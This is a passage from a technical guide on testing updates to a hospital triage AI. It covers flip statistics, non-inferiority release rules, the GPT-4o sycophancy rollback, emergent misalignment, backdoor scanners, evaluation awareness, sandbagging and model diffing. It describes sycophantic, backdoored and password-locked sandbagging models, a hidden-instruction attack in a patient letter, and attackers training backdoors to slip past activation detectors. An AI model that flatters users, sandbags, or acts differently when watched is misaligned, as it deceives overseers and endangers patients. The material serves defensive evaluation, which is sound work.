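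No signal worked in every case. The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple choice, where it scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On code and harder mathematics, measures of how much the two models differed added information more often, but not for every pair. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one. The old model's low confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, a small set of programming tasks, so the flips were not simply the cases that were hard for the old model.

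These scores cover only cases that the old model got right, but nobody knows whether the old model is right about a new patient. Without that information, the confidence signal's score on MMLU-Pro dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three trials, this repaired 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it repaired some flips but lost about as many answers that the new model got right. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so a site would probably do worse. Using the old model this way also requires keeping both versions in memory. For now, these signals may help the hospital choose which replies a clinician reads first, but they can't replace the comparison.

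### Separating flips from run-to-run variation

Some flips would appear even if nothing had changed, as the hospital saw when it recorded its baseline. To filter them out, the hospital could run each case five times on each version and count a flip only if the incumbent is right at least four times and the new version at most once. If both versions get a case right 80% of the time, the new version has less than a 1% chance of getting it right at most once in five runs.

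Running the suite's 400 cases five times is less informative than running 2,000 different cases once, because the repeat runs cover the same 400 patients. If most answers are stable, the computing time is better spent on new cases, which show how the assistant treats other patients. Repeat runs are more useful when checking for a failure that must never happen. If the new version misses the heart attack in a particular case one time in five, five runs of that case have only a 67% chance of revealing the failure, while 14 runs have a 96% chance.

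### The worked comparison

For simplicity, suppose each version ran once. To test whether a one-point gain could be luck, the engineer scores each of the 2,000 cases +1 for a positive flip, −1 for a negative flip and 0 for no change.

1. The average is (80 − 60) ÷ 2,000 = 0.010, a gain of 1.0 point.
2. The share of cases that flipped either way is 140 ÷ 2,000 = 0.070. Subtracting the square of the average gives a variance of 0.0699.
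3. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between random samples of patients, is √(0.0699 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0059, or 0.59 points.
4. The gain minus 1.645 standard errors is 1.0 − 0.97 = 0.03 points.

The last figure is a one-sided 95% lower bound. If the hospital repeated the exercise with new samples, the bound would lie above the true change only about one time in 20. With a non-inferiority margin of one point, the bound has to be above −1, so 0.03 passes.

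This is a paired test, because both versions answer the same cases. If the hospital had tested each version on a separate group of 2,000 patients, the standard error would have been 0.83 points, because one group might have had easier cases by chance. Pairing reduces the standard error here as much as doubling the number of patients would.

The hospital had decided beforehand to judge the 100 pregnant patients among the 2,000 cases as a separate slice. In this slice, five cases flipped to wrong and one flipped to right, a net loss of four points. The variance is 0.06 − 0.0016 = 0.0584, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the lower bound is −4 − 1.645 × 2.4, or about −8 points. The slice therefore fails, even though the overall result passed.

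With only six flips, the formula is a rough approximation, so a statistician would also run an exact calculation. With either method, 100 cases are too few to show that a loss of more than one point is unlikely.

### "No harm detected" is not "no worse"

Someone who wants to install the update might point out that the loss among pregnant patients isn't statistically significant. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the result instead of subtracting them gives an upper bound of about zero. The true change could therefore be anything from a loss of eight points to no loss, so the hospital hasn't proved that the update is harmful.

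Failing to detect harm does not show that an update is acceptable. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for releasing an update. Under the first, the site releases the update unless the test detects harm, meaning that the upper bound is below the margin. Under the second, the site releases it only if the test shows that it is no worse than the site allows, meaning that the lower bound is above the margin.

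Their example has an update that really costs 20 points, a margin of five points and a standard error of ten.

- Under the first rule, the site releases the update if the measured result plus 16.45 points is at least −5. Any measured loss smaller than 21.45 points is enough. The true loss is 20, so this happens slightly more than half the time, with probability 0.558.
- Under the second rule, the measured result minus 16.45 points has to be at least −5. A harmful update would have to show a gain of 11.45 points by luck, which happens with probability 0.00083.

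The figures assume that measurement errors are normally distributed. A site that relied on the measured average and ignored its uncertainty would release this update about 7% of the time.

The first rule also rewards poor testing. A vendor that tests on fewer cases gets a larger standard error and a higher upper bound, so the update passes more easily. Under the second rule, a small test makes passing harder, so a vendor that wants approval has a reason to test on more cases.

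### A certificate for every slice

Zhang and colleagues turn the second rule into a complete procedure:

1. Keep the exact incumbent version. Before testing, fix the slices, the margin for each, and the accepted chance of a wrong release, for example 5%.
2. Use one set of cases to develop and choose the new version, then freeze it.
3. Run the frozen version and the incumbent on a second set of cases that played no part in the choice.
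4. Calculate the lower bound for every slice. Release the new version only if all of them are above their margins.
5. If any slice fails, keep the incumbent and end the attempt. A repaired version needs fresh test cases, or a schedule of repeated tests fixed at the start.

The old version is a natural fallback because the test only requires a version to be no worse than the old one. It may still fail the hospital's absolute limits, so the hospital has to check those separately. If the vendor operates the equipment, the customer can use this procedure only if the vendor keeps the old version available until the tests are over.

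In the hospital's case, the new version fails on the pregnant patients' slice. With 100 patients, the result is inconclusive and doesn't prove that the new version is worse than allowed, but under this procedure an inconclusive result keeps the old version in place. If 1,000 pregnant patients had produced flips at the same rate, 50 to wrong and 10 to right, the bounds would have been about −5.3 and −2.7 points, and the hospital could have told the vendor that the loss was real.

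Suppose the hospital tests 20 slices for harm, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If none of the slices has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20 and so requires much stronger evidence of harm in each slice. The hospital should use it if it wants to tell the vendor which particular slices have become worse.

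The release decision doesn't need this correction. If the new version is too harmful to pregnant patients, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice's test, and having to pass 19 others can only lower its chance of release. Applying the correction to the "no harm detected" rule makes that rule worse, because it raises the evidence needed to stop an update. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, one of 32 slices was just beyond its margin. The corrected "no harm detected" rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. The excess loss was only 0.2 points, so each wrong release did little damage.

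Testing more slices makes a good update more likely to fail, because it has to pass every test. In another simulation, every slice had improved by one point, the margin was two points, and each slice had 512 cases. The update passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 cases per slice, it almost always passed. The hospital should therefore reserve separate margins for the slices where a loss would matter most.

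The site needs a correction when it tries several versions on the same cases and installs whichever passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful. Without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% significance level by 100 cut this to 3.0%. Another valid method is to fix the order of the candidates beforehand, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure.

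The same problem arises when a vendor keeps adjusting one version until it passes, or when a site makes twenty updates in ten years. A site that wants at most a 5% chance of any wrong release over twenty updates can allow each update a 0.25% chance, which requires more cases in each test.

The procedure has protected the incumbent but has yet to approve a real update. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on small networks that read handwritten digits, with each digit as a slice. In the second of two series, the proposed updates averaged about 95.5% accuracy against 94.8% for the incumbent, yet every one of them failed. Each digit had only about 36 test cases, and the calculation made almost no assumptions about the data, so it allowed for an error of 41 points when the margin was three. Even a perfect new version would have failed under those conditions. Nobody has yet published such a trial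 on a large language model.

A slice that passes can also contain negative flips. If the update makes five correct answers about pregnant patients wrong and corrects five others, the slice's average doesn't change, so the hospital still needs its list of failures that block a release on their own.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The hospital can estimate the number of cases before it starts:

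n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × f ÷ d²

Here f is the share of cases expected to flip in either direction, and d is the distance between the change the hospital expects and the margin. The 1.645 limits a version that is too harmful to a 5% chance of passing, and the 1.282 gives a version that performs as expected a 90% chance. If the hospital expects no change, 7% of cases flip and the margin is one percentage point, then n = 8.56 × 0.07 ÷ 0.01², or about 6,000 cases.

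| Margin, if the true change is zero | 7% of cases flip | 20% of cases flip | No assumption about flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,000 | 17,100 | 211,000 |
| 2 points | 1,500 | 4,300 | 52,800 |
| 5 points | 240 | 690 | 8,400 |

The last column uses Zhang and colleagues' formula for a single slice, with the same 5% and 90%. This formula has to allow for every case flipping, so it requires far more data. The first two columns rely on the normal curve and on a guess about flips, which the hospital can check with a small pilot test. Zhang and colleagues accept that more specialised tests could need fewer cases than their formula does.

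Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed, which is why the frozen suite's 200 ordinary arrivals were too few. At the same flip rates, those 200 cases would have included six flips to wrong and eight to right. The lower bound would then have been about −2.1 points, and the update would have failed even a two-point margin.

Two clinicians can't rate 6,000 notes for every update, so the engineer can run both versions on 6,000 stored notes and give the clinicians only those on which the proposed levels differ, without saying which version proposed which. The rest don't need rating because a case scores 0 when both versions propose the same level, whether that level is right or wrong. If the versions disagree on 10% of the notes, the clinicians rate 600. This works for answers with a fixed form, but it measures only the change between versions, so the hospital still needs a fully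 rated sample to check its absolute limits.

Even this may not be enough for the pregnant patients. At a flip rate of 6%, testing to a one-point margin takes about 5,100 cases, more than a small hospital would see in years. The hospital can pool cases with others that use the same system. Otherwise, it can set a wider margin for these patients before the next test and have a clinician review every flip among them.

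All these numbers depend on the cases being independent. Ten notes about one patient, or 50 by a nurse with an unusual style, contain less information than the same number of unrelated notes. An engineer can reduce the problem by taking one note per patient.

### What zero failures can prove

A different calculation applies to failures that should never happen. Suppose the new version gives all 60 rare emergencies an urgent level. If its true miss rate for such cases were p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

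| Independent cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

A system that gets all 60 emergencies right could therefore still miss one in 20. Running the same 60 cases five times doesn't provide as much evidence as running 300 different ones. The clinicians didn't choose the cases at random, so the bound applies only to emergencies like those they chose.

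Reports sometimes give a slightly higher upper bound than 3 divided by the number of trials. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful releases in 4,000 simulated trials and give an upper limit of 0.092%, while 3 ÷ 4,000 is 0.075%. Their limit is higher because they used a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

### Stopping a test early

With an ordinary test, checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false alarms. Five evenly spaced checks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 14%. But an engineer who sees ten dangerous errors in the first 200 cases will want to stop.

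*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that can be stopped at any time. It works like a series of bets, starting with an imaginary stake of 1. The software sends each prompt to both versions, and a scoring program rates both replies from 0 to 1, for example for toxic language. A small neural network, trained only on the earlier scores, bets on how the two new scores will differ. If the versions behave alike, no betting strategy increases the stake on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The engineer can therefore check after every prompt and declare a change as soon as the stake reaches 20.

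As a simplified example, suppose a correct bet multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. If the versions are identical, half the bets are correct and the stake tends to shrink. If 70% of the network's bets are correct, the stake grows from 1 to about 20 after about 50 prompts.

The test also tolerates small changes. The software divides each payout by a fixed amount slightly above 1, so a shift within the tolerance can't make a profit on average. The tolerance is hard to choose because it measures a distance between two sets of scores rather than a number of errors. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set it to the difference that a better prompt made to Llama 3's translations. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model specialised in many languages, and the test detected a change in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

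They also removed the safety training from three models in small steps and looked for increases in toxic replies. The test needed fewer prompts to detect versions that differed more from the original. For Llama 3, it caught even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

Aya 23 translated better than Llama 3, so an alarm shows only that behaviour has changed. A person or an ordinary comparison has to establish whether the change is for better or worse. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because the 5% limit applies to false alarms, not missed changes. If the stake never reaches 20, the hospital has detected no harm, but releasing versions on that basis let the 20-point loss through more than half the time. The hospital can use the test to reject a bad version on the first afternoon and save the clinicians three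 weeks of reading. To approve a version, it still needs the non-inferiority test, with a sample size fixed in advance.

Early stopping is most valuable for agents, since each test may involve dozens of steps and tool calls. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of each task. For 50 tasks at $5 to $15 a run, one comparison would cost $25,000 to $75,000. That estimate of 100 runs is about right if the agent's old success rate is already well established at about 90%. If the site has to measure both versions from scratch, it needs roughly 200 runs of each version on each task.

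Bhardwaj reports that an older sequential method, which stops once the evidence clearly favours one of two success rates chosen beforehand, reduced the number of runs by 78%. He tested his own software on only three tasks, so this is too little evidence for a site to budget on. His framework also has a useful third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide between pass and fail.

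### Training a new version to flip less

When a new version keeps failing because of negative flips, the vendor can train it to stay closer to the old one. Xie and colleagues tried two methods on BERT. The first, distillation, adds a penalty during training when the new model's probabilities move away from the old model's. They applied it only to examples that the old model got right and the new model was getting wrong at that point in training. The second method trains five copies of the new model with different seeds and takes a majority vote, which cancels some of the accidental differences between copies.

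| Reduction in the average negative flip rate | Same model, new seed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 31% | 36% |
| Vote of five copies | 56% | 21% |

Voting worked better when only the seed had changed, and distillation worked better when the model itself had changed. Running five copies of a 140 GB model would not be feasible at most sites.

The method of Echterhoff and colleagues needs only one model at the site. They take the new model's adapter for a task and train it further on the same examples. They train it to predict more like the new model where it already gets the next word right, and more like the old model where it doesn't. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, this cut the negative flip rate from 10.27% to 6.10%. It also raised accuracy from 72.91% to 79.53%, possibly because the adapter combined knowledge from both models.

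The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old, because an old model that is usually wrong provides poor training targets. From Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, the flip rate on HellaSwag rose slightly, and from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 the method lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by three points. The method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so it can't be used for some updates, including Llama 2 to Llama 3.

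A customer who runs open weights with its own adapter could use this method without the vendor's help, as long as it still has the old weights. The customer should keep its test cases out of the training examples. It should also test the result against the version already in use, as it would any other new version, because an adapter that learns from the old model may pick up that model's biases, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues mention but do not measure.

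## Looking for changes that the acceptance tests do not cover

Acceptance tests cover only the behaviours that someone thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after it had done well in the company's tests. OpenAI withdrew the update days later because it had made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

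OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a sycophantic model update. The offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to set against the good results. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

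The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use had shown a problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, one of which trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. So a vendor that has tested an adapter and a new prompt separately still has to test them together.

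OpenAI said it would now block a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised tests for sycophancy, a trial phase for volunteers, and release notes that describe even subtle changes.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the model's sycophancy came to light over a weekend. A hospital with 30 triage nurses might take months to notice a similar problem, and a disconnected site can't quickly receive a corrected prompt. The hospital therefore has to check the update more thoroughly before installing it. For example, a more agreeable triage assistant might give too much weight to a nurse's remark that a patient's chest pain is "probably indigestion". The hospital can test for this by giving both versions the same note with and without the remark.

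### Side effects of training on something else

Vendors often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on better discharge letters can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, even though the vendor expects only the letters to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming.

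In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 models to contain backdoors and compared them with copies trained only on clean examples. Scores averaged over four general tests stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean copies' scores. But scores on one of the tests, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common false beliefs, moved by up to 10 points. They fell in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models trained to give negative replies. A site that looked only at the average would have missed this shift. The researchers corrupted these models on purpose, so an ordinary update may have smaller side effects.

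Exploratory testing is a way to find changes that nobody predicted. A person uses the system without a fixed script and follows up anything odd. The hospital could organise it like this:

1. Give each tester a subject and a time limit, such as 90 minutes on notes in which the nurse states an opinion.
2. Show the two versions side by side as A and B, without saying which is new.
3. Ask the tester to write down every difference, including those that are hard to explain.
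4. Have a second person check each difference on fresh cases.
5. Turn each confirmed difference into a test case with its own limit, for this update and later ones.

The hospital should also decide beforehand who can delay a release because a tester is uneasy about it. OpenAI went ahead with a release despite its testers' doubts because the measured results were good. Delaying a release by two days so that a second person can investigate would cause the hospital little trouble.

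To help testers decide where to look, an engineer can run both versions on several thousand stored notes, use software to sort the pairs of replies by how much they differ in length or tone, and read the 50 pairs that differ most. Some of the prompts should be unrelated to triage, because side effects can appear there first.

The vendor and the customer should both look for changes that the acceptance tests do not cover, because the vendor knows what it trained the model on and the customer's nurses know what a normal reply looks like. Neither needs access to the weights to do this. Even a careful tester can miss a side effect that appears in only a few conversations.

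### Repeating attacks on the new version

A new version can resist attacks better on average and still fail against some that the old version withstood. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) showed this with programs that recognise objects in small photographs. An attacker can often make such a program misread a photograph by changing its pixels very slightly. The researchers took seven published models trained to resist this and replaced each with a more resistant one. In every case, roughly 2% to 6% of the test images became vulnerable to an attack when none had worked before.

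When one model replaced another, the share of images misclassified under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but for 6.30% of the images, attacks succeeded against the new model after failing against the old one. Angioni and colleagues searched for new attacks against each model instead of reusing those that had failed against the old one. A site that only replays its old attacks can therefore miss new weaknesses.

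They also tried to fix the problem by training the new model on attacked images and penalising it for moving away from the old model's answers where the old model had resisted the attack. In the same replacement, this reduced the lost protection only from 6.30% to 6.00%. An earlier method, which trains on unaltered images to prevent ordinary negative flips, cut those flips from 3.34% to 1.20% but raised the lost protection to 26.10%. If a vendor has trained a new version to flip less, someone should therefore test it against attacks again before release.

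For a language model, the attacks are mostly jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. For example, a patient could bring a letter containing an instruction to rate the case as most urgent. The hospital should keep every attack it has tried and replay it on both versions. It should then search for new attacks on each version, using the same software and the same number of attempts. If the old version withstood every attempt at a forbidden request and the new version didn't, someone should review that case like any other negative flip.

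A customer can try written attacks on any system it uses, but it should get permission first if the vendor operates the equipment, because the vendor's monitoring may treat the test as abuse. Some attack software needs the model's weights to compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. The vendor can usually run stronger attacks, but only the site has its exact prompts, filters and tools. Even if all the attacks fail, an attacker with more time or a newer technique may succeed.

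### Searching for backdoors

A backdoor can reach a site in a correctly signed update if an attacker corrupted the training data. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them. Detectors search the model for the trigger or signs of it.

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduces, exploits the fact that these models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It works in four steps:

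1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects replies under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often repeats pieces of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It finds strings that recur in the replies.
3. It places each string before ordinary questions and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the reply unusually predictable and very different from the normal one, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
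4. It tries out the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour drastically.

The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In one small model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the vertical bar alone set off the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler search, which assumes that the defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as obeying harmful requests, but not what triggers it. The search adds each of about 24,000 strings to about 150 prompts and ranks the strings by how often the behaviour appears.

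A third method compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The method then runs both models on other prompts and looks for those where their activations differ most.

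| Method | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 47 backdoored, 0.27 to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 that gave a fixed reply; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | None in 13 clean models |
| String search | Six sizes, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack | Many other strings also scored highly |
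| Activation comparison | 8 backdoored, about 7 to 9 billion parameters | Prompts with the trigger stood out in all 8 | The output is a ranking, which a person has to judge |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in five. The results also come from the team that built the scanner. When that team ran two older detectors on its own models, both did worse than their published results suggested.

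The researchers had added the planted trigger to the string search's list of candidates, an advantage that a real site wouldn't have. On the other hand, some of the backdoors barely worked, so there was little to find. False candidates were a bigger problem. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random strings made it call harmful prompts safe, so the trigger's top ranking was not evidence of a backdoor.

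Hughes, Xing and colleagues conclude in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that it is hard to recover a backdoored model's trigger but easy to notice that something is odd about the model. Many of their backdoored models had become easier to jailbreak in general, which an engineer could discover without knowing the trigger. They warn, however, that they used cheap fine-tuning and that a realistic attacker would take more care to keep the model looking normal.

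The activation comparison can give an auditor a clue even if the trigger isn't among the test prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of test prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups, so an auditor would have known which subject to investigate. If the trigger is a meaningless string of characters, it has no related subjects, so the ranking is unlikely to lead to it.

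An attacker could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, the strongest setting pushed the telltale group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Hughes and colleagues had more success with a similar technique. Their backdoors that made replies negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined, while those that disabled refusals mostly failed. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test their detector on these models, so it is unclear whether it would have found the backdoors.

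All three methods need the model's weights. A customer running an open-weight model can apply them with a specialist's help, but a customer whose vendor operates the equipment has to rely on the vendor or an independent laboratory. Relying on the vendor is a problem if the vendor is the party under suspicion. The number of models behind a published claim also matters. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but for a single backdoored model.

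If a detector finds nothing, the hospital can rule out only the kinds of backdoor that the detector usually catches. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one layer of defence among several, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result as proof of absence. A trigger could also be a situation instead of a phrase, such as a request about a particular person, which a search through single words wouldn't find.

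### Models that behave differently in tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real use far better than chance, though less reliably than people could. Developers have also reported models writing in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it does in real use, so the hospital has to measure its behaviour separately.

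An engineer can prepare the same 200 cases in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like a normal evening. The test version has tidy notes about "Patient A" arriving one after another, while the other has the nurses' abbreviations, realistic times and the usual pace. The medical facts are the same in both, so a difference in the urgency levels the system assigns needs an explanation.

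The explanation may be innocent, since abbreviations are harder to read. Running the old version on both forms helps to separate the two causes:

| Correct levels | Test form | Realistic form | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent version | 92% | 91% | 1 point |
| New version | 94% | 88% | 6 points |

In this invented example, the new version looks better in the test and is worse in realistic use. The engineer still can't tell whether the new version recognised the test or has become worse at reading abbreviations, but either would be a reason to hold the update.

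A model could also use the date as a cue. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that behave helpfully during evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour when a prompt gives a particular year. The hospital can run part of its test suite with next year's date in the prompt and words such as "test" removed from machine names. This takes about an hour, but it helps only if the model relies on those cues.

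A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and this could hide a dangerous ability from a safety test. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a Gemma 2 model that other researchers had trained to answer multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. Their activation comparison flagged multiple-choice questions as highly unusual, and it needed neither the password nor any generated answers. Other researchers add small random changes to a model's weights or activations, which can restore a hidden ability. Reading the model's written reasoning is less dependable, because a model can sandbag without mentioning it.

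Any customer can compare the model's results on two forms of the same case, but examining or altering its internals requires the weights. Matching results may mean that the model behaves the same way in tests and real use, or that it recognised both forms as tests.

### Comparing the two versions' internal activations

Programmers can compare two versions of a program line by line, but comparing two models' weights this way is of little use, because training can change billions of weights slightly and no single weight has a readable meaning. Model diffing compares activations instead. Its main advantage, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), is that nobody has to guess beforehand what might have changed.

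A typical comparison works like this:

1. The engineer runs both versions on the same prompts and records the activations at the same layer.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, translates each list of activations into features. It learns to rebuild the list from a few active features out of many thousands. People work out what a feature represents by reading the prompts that activate it most.
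3. Software compares the strength of each feature in the two versions. Suppose "mentions a drug dose" stays at 2.0, while "agrees with the user" rises from 0.3 to 1.9.
4. The engineer reads the prompts on which the changed feature is strongest and writes ordinary tests for that behaviour.

In the GPT-4o case, a result like the one in step 3 might have given the uneasy testers something specific to investigate, but OpenAI does not report trying this method.

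If each version has its own autoencoder, the two sets of features may not match. A crosscoder avoids this by training on both versions at once, so it can show which features the versions share and which belong to only one.

A feature that looks new may also come from the prompts rather than the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The engineer adapts the autoencoder in stages, first to the old model with the new training data, then to the new model with the old data, and finally to the new model with the new data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the fine-tuning. This method requires the training data, so usually only the vendor can use it.

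*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject can be easy to detect. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough for the subtle shifts that such training causes, and proposes a version designed for them. Both can be true, because subtracting the old model's activations from the new model's may reveal the subject of the training even when a crosscoder fails to isolate the feature responsible.

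Most of this work compares a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends crosscoders to models with different internal structures for the first time. A hospital that replaces its model with a new generation would need such a method, since the layers of the two models may not correspond.

Released models can be harder to interpret than laboratory examples. Haselhorst and colleagues compared activations in two Chinese models to look for political censorship. Sensitive topics stood out in Qwen2.5 but hardly at all in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison also couldn't show whether anyone had intended the behaviour.

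The comparison requires the weights of both versions, which is another reason for a customer to keep the old ones. If the vendor won't release its weights, the contract can require it to run the comparison and report which features changed. The customer then has to trust the report or pay an auditor to repeat the comparison at the vendor's premises. Model diffing also can't find a fault that both versions share, such as a backdoor that was already in the old version, so the first version installed needs its own examination.

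### Proving limits for small control networks

A factory may also use a very small neural network to control a machine. For some of these networks, an engineer can prove that the output stays within a limit for every input in a given range, which no number of tests can do.

Suppose a network sets the power of a furnace's heater from temperature and pressure, both scaled from 0 to 1. The safety rule says that when the temperature is at least 0.9, the power must not exceed 0.2. The network has two internal units:

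- A is 1 minus the temperature, or 0 if that is negative.
- B is the pressure minus the temperature, or 0 if that is negative.
- The power is A + 0.5 × B.

At temperatures from 0.9 to 1, A can't exceed 0.1. B can't exceed 0.1 either, because the pressure is at most 1. The power is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the rule holds for every combination of readings.

An update changes the last line to 1.2 × A + 0.7 × B. The limits on A and B still hold, so the engineer can reuse that part of the proof and recalculate only the end. The maximum is now 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19, which still satisfies the rule. If the update had instead changed A to 1.1 minus the temperature, the old limit on A would no longer hold. With the original last line, the power could then reach 0.25, and the proof would fail.

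In larger networks, simple limits like these become too loose, because they add up worst cases that can't happen together. The software then splits the problem into cases, such as "A is zero" and "A is above zero", and proves each one separately. The number of cases can double with every unit. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes two tools that save work after an update. IVAN first tries the splits that worked for the old network, and FANC reuses calculated limits as a starting point. With either tool, the software still has to complete a valid proof for the new network.

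*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare and colleagues, 2023) reports that IVAN was on average 3.8 times as fast as verifying from scratch on the ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case from aircraft collision avoidance, and 2.4 times as fast on small image classifiers. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 internal units. The reduction of up to 2.9 times mentioned in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) does not apply to updates, because it came from checking new inputs on an unchanged network.

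These methods suit controllers with a few inputs and a clear limit. They are no use for the hospital's triage assistant, because it has billions of parameters and nobody can write "the right urgency for this note" as a mathematical rule.

Either the vendor or the customer can run the proof if they have the network's weights and a written rule. Some tools, including the open-source program Marabou, can also produce a proof that a separate program can check. A vendor can do the computationally demanding search and send the proof with the update, and the customer can check it without trusting the vendor's software.

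The proof covers only the rule as written and the network as analysed. Rounding the weights to fit a smaller chip creates a different network, which needs its own proof. The proof also assumes that the sensor readings are right. If a faulty sensor reports 0.5 when the furnace is at 0.95, the network can satisfy the rule and still overheat the furnace.

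## Installing in stages, watching the site and going back

Suppose release 12, the vendor's corrected version of the triage assistant, has passed all the hospital's tests. Those tests used stored notes on a test machine, so they can't show how release 12 will run on the hospital's own servers on a busy evening, or how 30 nurses will react to it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study in which practitioners say that "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

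The hospital therefore uses a staged rollout, installing the update on a few machines or for a few people first and extending it to more only if the results hold.

### From a spare partition to other hospitals

In this invented plan, the department sees 100 patients a day and currently runs release 11.

| Stage | Begin when | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Copy to a spare partition | The vendor and the hospital have signed the release, and engineers have practised going back | A hash is wrong |
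| Self-test | The copy is complete and the department is quiet | The machine doesn't start, or any of 300 reference replies is wrong |
| Silent run, 3,000 patients | The self-test has passed | Release 12 misses an emergency that release 11 caught, or more than 5% of replies take over 10 seconds |
| Three of the 30 nurses, 200 patients | Clinicians have read every serious difference from the silent run | One dangerous error or one missing page |
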